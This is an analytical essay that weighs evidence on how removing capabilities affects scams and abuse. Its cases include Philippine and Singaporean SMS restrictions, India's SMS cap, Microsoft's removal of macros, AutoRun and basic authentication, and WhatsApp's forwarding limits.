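Officials reported 193 complaints a day in September 2024. Daily Tribune's *Spam, scam messages continue despite SIM registration; daily complaints dropped per DICT* (2024) compares this with 121,826 a day in December 2022. The December 2022 figure is about 80 times the NTC's own figure of 1,500, so the size of the drop means little. If the 193 is comparable with the 100 a day of March 2023, complaints had nearly doubled by September 2024.

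The other measure was a crackdown on offshore gaming operators, known as POGOs, some of which housed scam centres. After the president announced a ban on them in 2024, reports of spam and scam texts fell from 150,000–200,000 a day to 40,000–50,000, according to Malaya. These reports count individual messages, which probably explains why they far outnumber complaints. Every network was already under orders to block links by then, so the crackdown is a likelier cause of this fall than link blocking. But the NTC also saw scams moving to chat apps, and that shift may explain part of the fall.

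The crackdown also seems to have put some of the fake towers into circulation. The national police chief said devices from the closed centres had passed to smaller groups, and police arrested two former POGO workers for selling three text blasters.

Phone companies can do little about messages that bypass their networks, so removing other capabilities is more promising. In the second part of the investigation, published by PCIJ, the bank BDO called for phasing out the older network technology that fake towers exploit. That would close the route to everyone, though it would cause some difficulty for people with old phones. The central bank has ordered banks and e-wallets to stop using one-time passwords for high-risk transactions, which would prevent thieves from phishing those codes whichever route a message takes. Marie and two other victims in the investigation had each entered a one-time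 password, so their banks treated the payments as valid.

### Singapore's banks stop sending links

Nine months before Globe's block, scammers in Singapore sent texts that appeared in the official thread of the bank OCBC, and at least 469 customers lost at least S$8.5 million in total (Malay Mail, 2022). On January 19, 2022, MAS and ABS (2022), Singapore's financial regulator and its banking association, announced that banks would within two weeks remove clickable links from texts and emails to retail customers.

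Once banks stopped putting links in their texts, any link in a text that appeared to come from a bank was fake. Scammers and everyone else could still send links, but a customer who knew the rule could recognise the scam without any software or risk of a false positive. Customers lost the convenience of tapping a link, but they could open the bank's app instead. Globe followed by July 2024, removing links from its official advisories so that customers could tell real ones from fakes.

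The weakness is that customers have to know the rule and remember it when a message frightens them.

Singapore also considered removing links from text messages in general. When a member of parliament asked about this in September 2022, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (2022) gave two reasons for deciding sector by sector. Links make services easier to use, and the government had needed them to get people vaccinated against COVID-19. Scammers might also switch to other channels, so removing links would not eliminate phishing. Government agencies could therefore keep sending links if necessary, but the links had to lead to addresses ending in ".gov.sg", and the linked pages could not ask for login details.

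The second restriction, on sender names, came in stages. Businesses can send texts under a name instead of a number, and scammers had been copying those names. In March 2022, Singapore opened a voluntary registry, and the companies that relay bulk texts had to block texts from anyone else using a registered name. Registration became compulsory for organisations on January 31, 2023, and texts under unregistered names were then labelled "Likely-SCAM". By that month, more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). Labelled texts were still delivered, so if a clinic had not heard of the registry, its patients would still have received its appointment reminders, marked as likely scams.

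Mobile World Live described the labels as a transition towards blocking all unregistered names, but a police advisory in December 2024 still described the system as tagging messages from those names.

### Did text scams fall in Singapore?

IMDA reports that text message scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The banks began removing links and the voluntary registry started in that period, so the figure doesn't show the effect of either measure alone.

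The 64% fall is also measured from an unusual peak, because the OCBC scam took place largely in the last quarter of 2021. According to IMDA, texts accounted for about 8% of scam reports in the second quarter of 2022, compared with an average of 10% in 2021. If the total number of reports was about the same in both quarters, a 64% fall implies that texts accounted for about 22% in the last quarter of 2021, more than twice that year's average. Measured against the yearly average, their share fell by only a fifth. If total reports had also grown by 25% from an average quarter of 2021, there would have been as many text scams as in that average quarter.

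IMDA later said that text scams fell by 70% in the three months after the labels appeared, according to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing*. The OCBC wave can't explain that drop. But Singapore's phone companies had also begun automatically filtering malicious links on October 31, 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration*, so detection may account for part of it.

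Total scams kept rising. Singaporeans reported more than 51,000 in 2024, the most ever, and lost S$1.1 billion, about 70% more than in 2023 (Chua, 2025, *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*). Nine-tenths of scams had never involved a text, so the text measures could not have prevented most of the growth even if they had worked perfectly, and the increase doesn't show that they failed.

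Police did see displacement in the scams that the registry targeted. Fraudsters had often posed as the Land Transport Authority (LTA), but these scams decreased significantly once unregistered names carried a label. According to Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024), the criminals then "pivoted to other means". Police had received at least 17 reports of LTA phishing since December 1, with losses of at least S$33,000. The force's September advisory, *Police advisory on phishing scams and usage of online messaging channels* (2024), identifies iMessage and RCS as channels the registry doesn't cover. These messages appear alongside ordinary texts, so a victim may not notice that they lack the registry's protection.

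By February 2026, scammers were also sending fake toll notices to travellers and people using their phones abroad, according to The Online Citizen's *Public warned of LTA and Royal Malaysia Police phishing scams targeting travellers* (2026). Some of the texts used sender names that the government had retired, including "LTA". Any text from "LTA" was therefore now fake, as was any link in a bank's text.

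Scams and cybercrime in Singapore fell by almost a quarter in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) credits new requirements for online platforms with significant decreases on Facebook, WhatsApp, Telegram and others. But cases on TikTok rose by 37.8%.

Scammers in both countries therefore moved to much the same internet services, but the measures differed in the burden they imposed. Singapore's restrictions fell mainly on organisations, which could register a name or send customers to an app, and left people free to text each other links. Singapore has published no evidence that this leniency made its measures much less effective, though a strict comparison would need equivalent scam figures from both countries.

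### India's limit on daily texts

In India, small fines had not stopped telemarketers from flooding people with unwanted texts. On September 27, 2011, the regulator, TRAI, limited every SIM card to 100 texts a day, and it soon raised the limit to 200.

Most people never send that many, but telemarketers could get round the limit by buying more SIM cards, which are cheap. Sending a million texts a day required 5,000 cards, which was inconvenient but feasible. Most of those TRAI had consulted foresaw this. Of the 53 that responded, only four supported a cap, and two state-owned phone companies said it wouldn't help.

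Some honest users had no good substitute. Kothari (2012) notes in *Free speech in telecommunications* that disability groups objected because people with hearing disabilities depended on texts to communicate by phone.

A campaign group called Telecom Watchdog challenged the cap in the Delhi High Court, which ruled on July 13, 2012. In *Telecom Watchdog vs Union Of India & Another*, Sikri (2012) reasoned that TRAI could cap unwanted commercial texts because purely commercial advertising has little or no protection as free speech in India, and recipients have a right to be left alone. But the court objected that TRAI's stated aim was to stop telemarketing, and the cap treated people who were sharing information or opinions the same as telemarketers. The court upheld the cap for commercial texts and struck it down for all others, while leaving TRAI free to write a better rule.

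Under the ruling, whether a burden on ordinary users is lawful depends on whether the burden on each group serves the rule's purpose. The Philippine order would be vulnerable to the same argument, since it blocks links from people who have nothing to do with fraud. Its defenders could reply that people can still send the same link through an app, whereas the Indian cap limited how many texts anyone could send.

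The court's distinction is fair but hard to apply. To cap only commercial texts, a phone company has to know which texts are commercial, which TRAI later conceded is impossible without intruding on private messages. In effect, the court replaced the simple removal of a capability with a rule that again depends on detection.

Four days later, a telecoms tribunal struck down the limit in a separate case, but the Supreme Court suspended that decision in December, according to TelecomTalk's *Supreme Court Restores 200 SMS Cap Limit*.

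By then TRAI was also using price to discourage bulk texting. From November 2012, phone companies could offer discounts on only the first 100 texts a day from each SIM card, and had to charge at least half a rupee for each one after that. Sending a million texts a day from one card would have cost about 500,000 rupees. Telemarketers could avoid the charge by spreading their texts over many cards, but Indian Railways, which sends bulk texts about train operations and safety, had to pay it. Complaints about unwanted messages were still rising in 2017.

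The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) abolished the minimum price in June 2020. TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff (Sixty Fifth Amendment) Order, 2020* (2020) explains that the minimum price had become unnecessary because a newer system registers commercial senders, detects unwanted messages and disconnects offenders. Some phone companies wanted to keep the minimum price as a backstop, arguing that the new system acts only after unwanted texts have gone out. TRAI agreed about the delay, but concluded that advance limits on everyone's personal texts "may cause more harm than intended benefits".

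## Email attachments, Office macros and old login methods

Email providers, like India's regulator, have mostly preferred detection to limits on everyone. They let anyone email anyone and filter out the bad messages. But Microsoft, which makes Windows, Office and the email service Exchange Online, has removed several email and file features that helped attackers break into computers and accounts.

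### Macros and the mark on internet files

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. An accountant might write one that turns a month of sales figures into a report. Most macros use the language VBA (Visual Basic for Applications), though some Excel files contain an older type, XL4. Macros can also download and run other software, so an attacker could email a fake invoice and take over the computer of anyone who opened it and let its macro run.

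*That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* (Ducklin, 2022) traces macro abuse back to 1995, when a virus called Concept spread through Word files. Microsoft later added a warning, so that macros ran only if the user clicked a button. Attackers then put instructions in the document, often with an arrow pointing to the button and a believable reason to click it.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes how the block works:

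1. When someone downloads a file or saves an attachment, Windows adds a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, which records that the file came from the internet.
2. When the user opens the file, Office checks for the mark.
3. Macros in a marked file still run if the file is in a folder designated as trusted, if a trusted publisher has digitally signed them, if the organisation's policy allows them, or if the user had enabled them in that file before the change.
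4. Otherwise, Office blocks them and shows a warning that has no button to enable them.

Users can still remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that macros were already off by default, so the change mainly removed the one-click way to turn them on. An accountant who needs a macro has to learn the new steps only once, but an attacker has to talk every victim through them.

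Microsoft started the block with preview users in April 2022 and withdrew it in early July. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reports that customers found out when one of them asked about it in the comments under Microsoft's announcement and an employee confirmed the withdrawal. Microsoft cited user feedback and called the reversal temporary.

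Microsoft did not say what users had complained about. But when it resumed the block later that month, it had clarified its guidance on files stored on company networks and on SharePoint, its document-sharing service, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022). Office can treat a file on a company's own network as though it came from the internet, depending on how the user accesses it. The block doesn't depend on detecting whether a macro is malicious, but it does depend on identifying where the file came from, which Office can get wrong.

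### What the campaign counts measure

The security firm Proofpoint tracks malicious email by "campaign", a set of related messages that its researchers have analysed by hand. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that campaigns using VBA or XL4 macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives some of the monthly numbers behind that figure.

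| What the campaign used | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | just under 70 | just over 21 |
| Container or shortcut files | about 70 | nearly 200 |
| Shortcut files alone | fewer than 10 | just over 70 |

A container, such as a RAR archive or an ISO disk image, is a file that holds other files. Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but often didn't mark the document inside, so Office showed the old button to enable macros. A container could also hold a shortcut file that started a malicious program without any macro.

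Container and shortcut campaigns rose by about 130, while VBA campaigns fell by nearly 50. The difference doesn't show that attacks became more common overall, because XL4 campaigns also fell and some containers held documents with macros. The counts don't measure infections or losses either, since each campaign counts as one regardless of how many emails it includes or how much harm it does. A single criminal group can also distort the totals, as the group behind the Emotet malware did when it caused a spike in XL4 campaigns in March 2022.

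The timing also makes it harder to credit the VBA block with the fall, because Proofpoint's count ended in June and the block reached Office's main release channel only on July 27. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers had begun looking for ways round the block as soon as Microsoft announced it. According to Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Microsoft had turned off XL4 macros by default in Microsoft 365 by February, so part of the fall did follow a restriction already in force. Other causes may also have contributed, since Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, quoted by Mello (2022) in *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*, said that attackers had been diversifying for years.

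Announcing a removal in advance gives both honest users and attackers time to prepare. Microsoft could hardly have avoided giving notice, since businesses needed time to find and sign the macros they relied on.

### Whether the substitutes worked as well

Figures from a second security company, Sophos, broadly agree with Proofpoint's. Wixey reports that between April and September 2022, Sophos detected fewer malicious files in the usual Office formats and more malicious disk images. Detections of ordinary archives such as ZIP changed little until a spike in September.

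The new attacks were often more complicated. In several cases that Sophos investigated in August, the victim received an email with a link to a file-sharing site and downloaded a virtual disk. A shortcut on the disk ran a script that loaded the malicious program. Each extra step gives the victim another chance to become suspicious and security software another chance to block the attack.

Microsoft then restricted one of the substitutes with a November 2022 update that fixed part of the problem with disk images. The leading criminal groups used ISO files much less afterwards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023). Use of shortcut files had already peaked in June and September. Some groups tried HTML smuggling, which hides an encoded malicious file inside a web page attached to the email, and others turned to PDFs. One group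 that had relied almost entirely on macros used as many as six different methods in a single month.

Macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data in early 2023, and the company's *Crime Finds a Way* found that attackers had not settled on one reliable replacement. If disk images or PDFs had worked as well as macros, criminals would presumably have stayed with them. This is fairly good but indirect evidence that the substitutes were worse, since none of these figures count successful infections. Proofpoint also thinks the constant experimentation shows that some groups have plenty of time and skill.

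Many attackers eventually stopped attaching files and sent links instead. ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reports Proofpoint data on the shift. Microsoft could make macros harder to use because few people need to run macros emailed by strangers. Blocking links in email would affect nearly everyone, as Globe's block on links in texts did.

### USB drives that ran programs automatically

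There is better data on the effects of Microsoft's earlier removal of AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program, such as an installer, when someone plugged in a USB drive. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers, used AutoRun to spread on shared drives.

Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, attributed 43% of the infections they analysed to AutoRun (26% through removable drives and 17% through network drives). They could not tell how each computer had been infected, so they made the strong assumption that each worm's infections were split equally among the ways it could spread.

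Microsoft phased the feature out slowly. It announced the change in April 2009, built it into Windows 7 and offered it as an optional download for older versions that November. In February 2011, it began sending the update automatically to computers running Windows XP and Vista, and more than 500 million computers installed it.

By May 2011, infections per scanned computer by malware that used AutoRun were 59% below the 2010 rate on XP and 74% below it on Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The data came from Microsoft's free malware removal tool, which ran on over 600 million computers a month. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) gives totals of about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 and just over 400,000 in May 2011.

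June 2010 was a peak, so comparing May 2011 with that month alone could exaggerate the effect. But infections also fell by 62% to 82% from January to May 2011, depending on the version of Windows, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011). These falls are about as large as those from the 2010 rate, so most of the drop came after January rather than continuing an earlier decline. Infections fell this much even though many of these worms had other ways to spread. Conficker, for instance, could also guess passwords and exploit a flaw in Windows.

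Attempts to infect computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software also fell, because fewer infected machines were trying to spread worms. A worm outbreak grows only if each infected computer infects more than one other on average. If that average is 1.2 and an update prevents a third of those infections, the average drops to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks even among people who never install the update.

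Displacement was probably small at first because a worm already in circulation can't switch methods unless someone rewrites it or sends it new instructions, whereas a criminal gang that emails macros can change its attachments the next morning. Other malware continued to thrive, and *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) described a return of AutoRun malware by December 2012.

Honest users lost little, since they could still install software from a USB drive but had to start the installation themselves instead of being prompted. Microsoft left AutoRun on for CDs and DVDs, which rarely spread malware because people burn discs less often than they plug in drives. It also offered a tool to reverse the change. *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) explains that Microsoft had not wanted to shut off a useful feature without consulting the businesses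 that relied on it.

The Register reports that XP and Vista had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the automatic update than in the three months before it. If an earlier update would have worked as well, each quarter of delay for the consultation could have allowed on the order of a million more infections.

### Logins that needed only a password

Basic authentication is an old way for an email program to log in. The program sends only a username and password, so the provider can't also ask for a code from the user's phone. Modern authentication uses a temporary token and can require that second check.

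Attackers exploited this with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on a huge number of accounts so that no single account gets locked. According to Office 365 for IT Pros (2020), Microsoft revealed in early 2020 that spraying had compromised 480,000 accounts and that 99% of these attacks used basic authentication.

Greg Taylor, the Microsoft manager who ran the project to retire it, describes the limits of detection in a talk, *Turning things off is harder than it looks*. Some signs of an attack are obvious. Over three days, one customer recorded 3,381 successful logins, 1,300 wrong passwords and nearly 14,000 attempts to use accounts that did not exist. But when an attacker guesses correctly, the login can look just like the owner checking their email, and Taylor said he could not tell from a successful login whether someone had already compromised the account.

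When the project began, about 70 million user accounts in four million organisations used basic authentication. Many other organisations had it switched on but didn't use it. Microsoft disabled it for them first, which protected them from password spraying with almost no disruption. In early 2022, Microsoft also switched off some email connections at selected organisations for 36 hours to get their attention, but nobody in the first batch noticed.

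Microsoft began the final shutdown of basic authentication for seven types of email connection in October 2022. About 20,000 customers had asked for more time, and by the second half of October about 30,000 organisations had switched some of it back on. Even with no overlap, the two groups made up little more than 1% of the original four million. By then Microsoft was blocking around 30 million login requests an hour. Connections using basic authentication were close to zero by July 2023, according to Practical 365's *Four-Year Campaign to Eradicate Basic Authentication*.

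There is no equally good figure for how many break-ins this prevented. Microsoft reported that customers who had disabled basic authentication suffered 67% fewer compromises than those still using it. But customers who disable it voluntarily probably take more care in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

A few customers had serious problems. An ambulance service that relied on email for pick-up instructions stopped receiving them until its administrators found the cause and restored the connection. Old phone settings caused trouble on a larger scale because people who bought a new iPhone copied their settings across and unknowingly kept using basic authentication. Apple wrote software that used the stored password once to get a token, then deleted the password from the phone. Millions of devices switched over this way without any action by their owners.

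Printers and scanners were harder to fix. Many email scanned documents using SMTP AUTH, and only the manufacturer can update them to use modern authentication. Taylor said many could not be updated and would have to be replaced, so Microsoft left basic authentication available for sending mail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) reports that customers get "many blank looks" when they ask manufacturers about their plans. Customers whose devices can't be updated usually have to send mail through a different service.

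Microsoft has postponed this last step more than once. According to its *Exchange Online to retire Basic Auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)*, it will turn the method off by default at the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. It plans to announce a final removal date in the second half of 2027.

### Why nobody removed email from strangers

Spam has always been a far larger problem than malicious macros. A provider could stop almost all of it by delivering messages only from people in the recipient's address book, but this would also block job offers, enquiries from new customers, and messages from old friends with new addresses. Because no company controls all email, a provider that refused strangers' messages would mainly drive its customers to rivals.

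Blocking all email from strangers would make little sense because filtering works well. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Suppose that half of all email from strangers is spam, that each spam message would do five cents of harm if delivered, and that no spam would move to other channels if email from strangers were blocked. With a free filter that catches 99.9% of spam, blocking all email from strangers is better only if a legitimate message is worth less than 0.005 cents. With a filter that catches 90%, the threshold is half a cent.

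False positives are uncommon and usually do little harm. In 2015, Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 50 wanted messages a day would have at most about one misfiled every 40 days, and could still find it in the folder. But this figure is old, and it is the company's own average. Large providers publish little about their current error rates, and a small business whose newsletters keep going to spam may fare much worse than the average.

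Email filters have information that a magazine editor or a bank customer on the phone lacks. An email provider sees the same sender write to thousands of people, some of whom report the message. It can also check the sender's server, the attachment and the destination of any link. Even if AI makes every phishing email different, the attacker still has to send it from somewhere and usually needs the victim to open a file or visit a site.

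Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about 51% of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The study included only messages Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how many AI-written ones got through, but it does show that filters can still catch AI-written spam in large quantities.

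For example, in August 2025 Microsoft detected an attack that hid malicious code in an image file by disguising it with business vocabulary. Microsoft concluded that AI had probably written the code. Its filters could still use other evidence, such as the sender and recipient addresses being the same, with the real targets hidden in the blind-copy field.

Business email compromise is more worrying because a criminal needs to send only one convincing message, which may contain no link or attachment. Microsoft cites FBI figures for 2021 of 19,954 complaints about compromised business and personal email accounts, with losses of nearly $2.4 billion. That is about $120,000 per complaint, so a filter that misses very few messages can still allow large losses. Blocking unknown senders would not stop them all, because some messages come from the hijacked account of a colleague or supplier. As with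 cloned voices, it is safer to check by another route, such as phoning a known number to confirm new bank details.

Filtering also works alongside action against the businesses that supply spammers. Faulhaber and colleagues reported that the number of spam messages blocked by one Microsoft service fell from 89.2 billion in July 2010 to 25 billion in June 2011, mainly because two botnets (networks of hijacked computers that sent the spam) were shut down.

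A recent target was Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out fake login pages. In December 2025, it accounted for 76% of the phishing sites that hid behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors such as security scanners. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, the volume of email linked to Tycoon2FA had fallen by 92% since an operation against it began. Its share of the CAPTCHA sites had dropped to 12%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of its customers had moved to other operators.

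Displacement was incomplete in another type of email fraud. Proofpoint's *Fraud Trends* reports that extortion emails fell from 122 million a month to 38 million between March 2024 and February 2025, while advance-fee fraud, which asks victims to pay a fee to receive a larger sum, rose from 38 million to 56 million. Even if the entire increase came from former extortionists, it replaced only about a fifth of the lost volume. Proofpoint suggests that better filtering may explain the fall in extortion, but so might fewer people falling for it.

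### The cap that customers defeated

Spammers also send email from ordinary business accounts that they have hijacked or opened themselves. In April 2024, Microsoft proposed limiting each Exchange Online mailbox to 2,000 recipients outside its organisation in 24 hours. The existing limit was 10,000 recipients, whether inside or outside the organisation.

Microsoft's data indicated that the cap would affect few mailboxes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). But some of those mailboxes sent important messages. One reader of the article described an organisation that each year sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days. Under the cap, a single mailbox would have needed 19 days. Another reader, who worked in local government, had to send residents official messages that didn't fit the rules of commercial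 mailing services.

Microsoft directed customers to a poor substitute, a bulk email service that charged for usage and, according to the article, took many complicated steps to set up as of 2024. A customer commenting on Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) complained that spammers were already using that service to send phishing emails. If so, the cap would have pushed honest customers towards an awkward product without stopping determined spammers from using it.

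Microsoft postponed the cap and then, on January 6, 2026, cancelled it indefinitely. The company said it would look for "smarter, more adaptive approaches" to dealing with abuse.

Its next restrictions were aimed at newer accounts. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) set out a change that the company planned to complete by the end of November. Organisations on a free trial can now write to only 500 outside recipients a day instead of 5,000. Paying organisations get 10% of their normal allowance in their first 30 days and 25% in the next 30. The normal daily allowance for an organisation with n paid email licences is

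500 × n^0.7 + 9,500

With 100 licences, that comes to about 22,000 recipients a day, but only about 2,200 a day in the first 30 days. A spammer who opens a new account has to wait two months for the full allowance or hijack an older account. The organisation with 38,000 renewal notices can keep sending them as before if it has been a customer for more than 60 days and stays within its overall allowance.

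## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages

Email filters work well partly because the provider can read the mail, but WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so it can't read what its users send. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, explain that encryption rules out the methods public social networks use to find harmful posts.

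In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed innocent people. Scroll.in put the number of deaths at 22. WhatsApp could not find the rumours and delete them, so it limited forwarding, which slowed both true and false messages.

### What WhatsApp could observe

Some information on WhatsApp isn't encrypted. According to *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020), the company scans profile photos and information about groups for signs of illegal activity. That may expose a group that openly sells drugs, but not a rumour passing between families.

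Each WhatsApp message also carries a hidden counter that goes up whenever someone forwards it, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to the app. The counter doesn't record who wrote the message or who passed it on. The app can therefore enforce a limit without anyone at the company reading messages. Once a message has passed through a chain of five or more people, the app labels it "forwarded many times".

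This label is a crude detector of false rumours. A professional fact-checker working with Liu and colleagues examined 2,019 labelled items from groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and judged 401 of them, about 20%, to be misinformation. More than half of the labelled items were ordinary greetings, advertisements, jokes, news and religious messages. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) found misinformation rates of over 25% in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia, but its samples were small. The Indian sample came from 31 Hindu men in a single village.

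A hit rate of 20% would be far too low to justify deleting messages or banning senders, but it can justify making a message slightly harder to forward. The label also does not affect most conversations. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) found it on only about 1% of the content that Indian and Brazilian users donated for research.

Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones. But they looked for harmful messages only among those labelled as heavily forwarded, so the figure partly reflects the difference between viral and non-viral messages. In a fairer comparison, harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless viral ones, which still gives some reason to slow the messages that travel furthest.

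### From 256 chats to one

| Date | Forwarding limit |
|---|---|
| Originally | 256 chats at once |
| July 2018 | 20 chats in a worldwide test, 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 chats worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1 chat at a time for heavily forwarded messages |
| 2022 | 1 group chat at a time for any message already forwarded |

WhatsApp announced the Indian test on July 19, 2018, the same day the government warned that it might sue the company over false news, according to Fortune (2018). In India, WhatsApp also removed the button for quickly forwarding pictures and videos. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) said the changes were meant to keep the app a private messaging service. An update on January 21, 2019 extended the limit of five to everyone.

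The one-chat limit followed on April 7, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) describes the aim as giving accurate information time to spread as far as false claims.

### What the 70% drop leaves out

WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced total forwarding by 25% worldwide. About two weeks after the one-chat limit began, the company announced that heavily forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

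Much of that fall may follow directly from the lower limit. If everyone who forwarded these messages had been sending them to five chats, a limit of one would cut the number of forwards by 80% unless people forwarded the message again. WhatsApp had also seen a significant increase in forwarding in the preceding weeks, so the fall was measured from an unusually high starting point. The count also excludes rumours that people copy into new messages instead of forwarding.

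The company's figures also don't distinguish true messages from false ones. If both fell by 70%, people would see far fewer viral falsehoods, but the same share of viral messages would be false.

Seeing fewer false messages may not change what people believe. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* describes an experiment that reduced users' exposure to pictures and videos on WhatsApp in the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. More than 700 users took part, according to CSMaP, the New York University research centre that ran it. Participants saw significantly fewer false rumours, but their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate. A few weeks may be too short to change beliefs, and the participants' friends were still receiving the rumours. A permanent limit on everyone could have a larger effect.

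WhatsApp has not published an estimate of how many killings the limits prevented. One would be difficult to make because the number of mob attacks also depends on local politics, policing and whether anyone starts a new rumour. Averages are also a poor guide, because a mob needs only one rumour and a few dozen people who believe it.

### Three rounds of forwarding

A simplified example shows why a limit can have a large effect on some messages and little on others. Suppose every chat is a group of ten people who haven't seen the message. One person sends it to as many groups as the limit allows, and a fixed share of those who receive it do the same. The limit applies from the start, and nobody forwards twice. The table gives the number of people reached after three rounds.

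| Limit | One in ten recipients forwards it | Half of recipients forward it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups | 84,200 | 2,020,200 |
| 5 groups | 1,550 | 32,550 |
| 1 group | 30 | 310 |

Suppose each person can forward a message to at most five groups of ten people, and one in ten recipients does so. The message reaches 50 people in the first round, 250 in the second and 1,250 in the third. Each round is five times as large as the last because the multiplier is the limit times the group size times the share of recipients who forward, or 5 × 10 × 0.1. If the multiplier is below one, the message dies out, as a computer worm does.

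A limit of one reduces the multiplier to one, so the message reaches a constant ten new people each round. If half of recipients forward it, the multiplier is back to five even with a limit of one. The message then starts from a smaller base but grows as fast as the less contagious one did under the limit of five.

Group size matters just as much. Daniels, a WhatsApp vice-president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that most groups in Brazil had about six people. With a forwarding limit of one, more than one in six recipients in groups of that size would have to forward a message for its spread to grow. But the median group in Liu and colleagues' sample had 104 members, where slightly under 1% would be enough.

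### A simulation with real groups

Real groups overlap, so many recipients have already seen a message. Melo, Vieira and colleagues accounted for this in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) by simulating how a message spreads through networks of real groups. They joined 6,470 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections, mapped which groups shared members, and tracked how images moved between them.

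Their simulation adapts an epidemic model. At first everyone is "susceptible", meaning they haven't seen the message, except for one random user who has it. That user sends it to some of their groups, up to the limit, and all the members become "exposed". Each exposed person then has some chance of becoming "infected", which means passing the message on to their own groups. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or has infected everyone.

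Melo and colleagues compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256. In their results, limits slowed a message's spread about tenfold, however contagious it was. In their conclusion, they report that low limits can slow it up to a hundredfold compared with 256. Yet a highly contagious message still reached the whole network quickly. A message forwarded to five full groups can reach 1,280 people, many of whom belong to other groups. In the Indian network, connected groups were about three steps apart on average.

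The basic model understates what a forwarding limit can do because it assumes that infected users never lose interest. In the model, a message eventually reaches everyone connected to its starting point, so a limit can only delay it. Real messages fade, and about 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group lasted no more than two days. A tenfold delay could prevent most people from ever seeing such an image.

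Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which messages expire. With a limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 reached nearly all. But they report this version only for a limit of five, so it doesn't show how much the limit would reduce the number of people reached. When they used the actual delays between posts in India, a message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes. Some of that speed came from automated, spam-like posting, which would be less common in family groups.

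The simulation predates the one-chat limit, and there is little direct evidence of how that limit affected the spread of messages. *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024), a study of over 760,000 messages from 1,600 Indian groups, found that widely shared messages mostly spread through long chains of people rather than by going to many groups at once. It attributes this to the limits, which is plausible, but all the messages date from after the limits, so there are no earlier messages to compare them with.

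### Health advice, organisers and workarounds

WhatsApp acknowledged in 2020 that people also forward useful information, jokes and prayers, and that some had used the app to organise public support for health workers. If a fifth of heavily forwarded messages are false and the limit reduces all kinds by the same proportion, it stops four other forwards for every false one. Ignoring workarounds, the limit is worthwhile if a false forward does more than four times as much harm as the average other forward does good. That is easy to believe if the others are mostly good-morning greetings, but harder if many contain sound medical advice.

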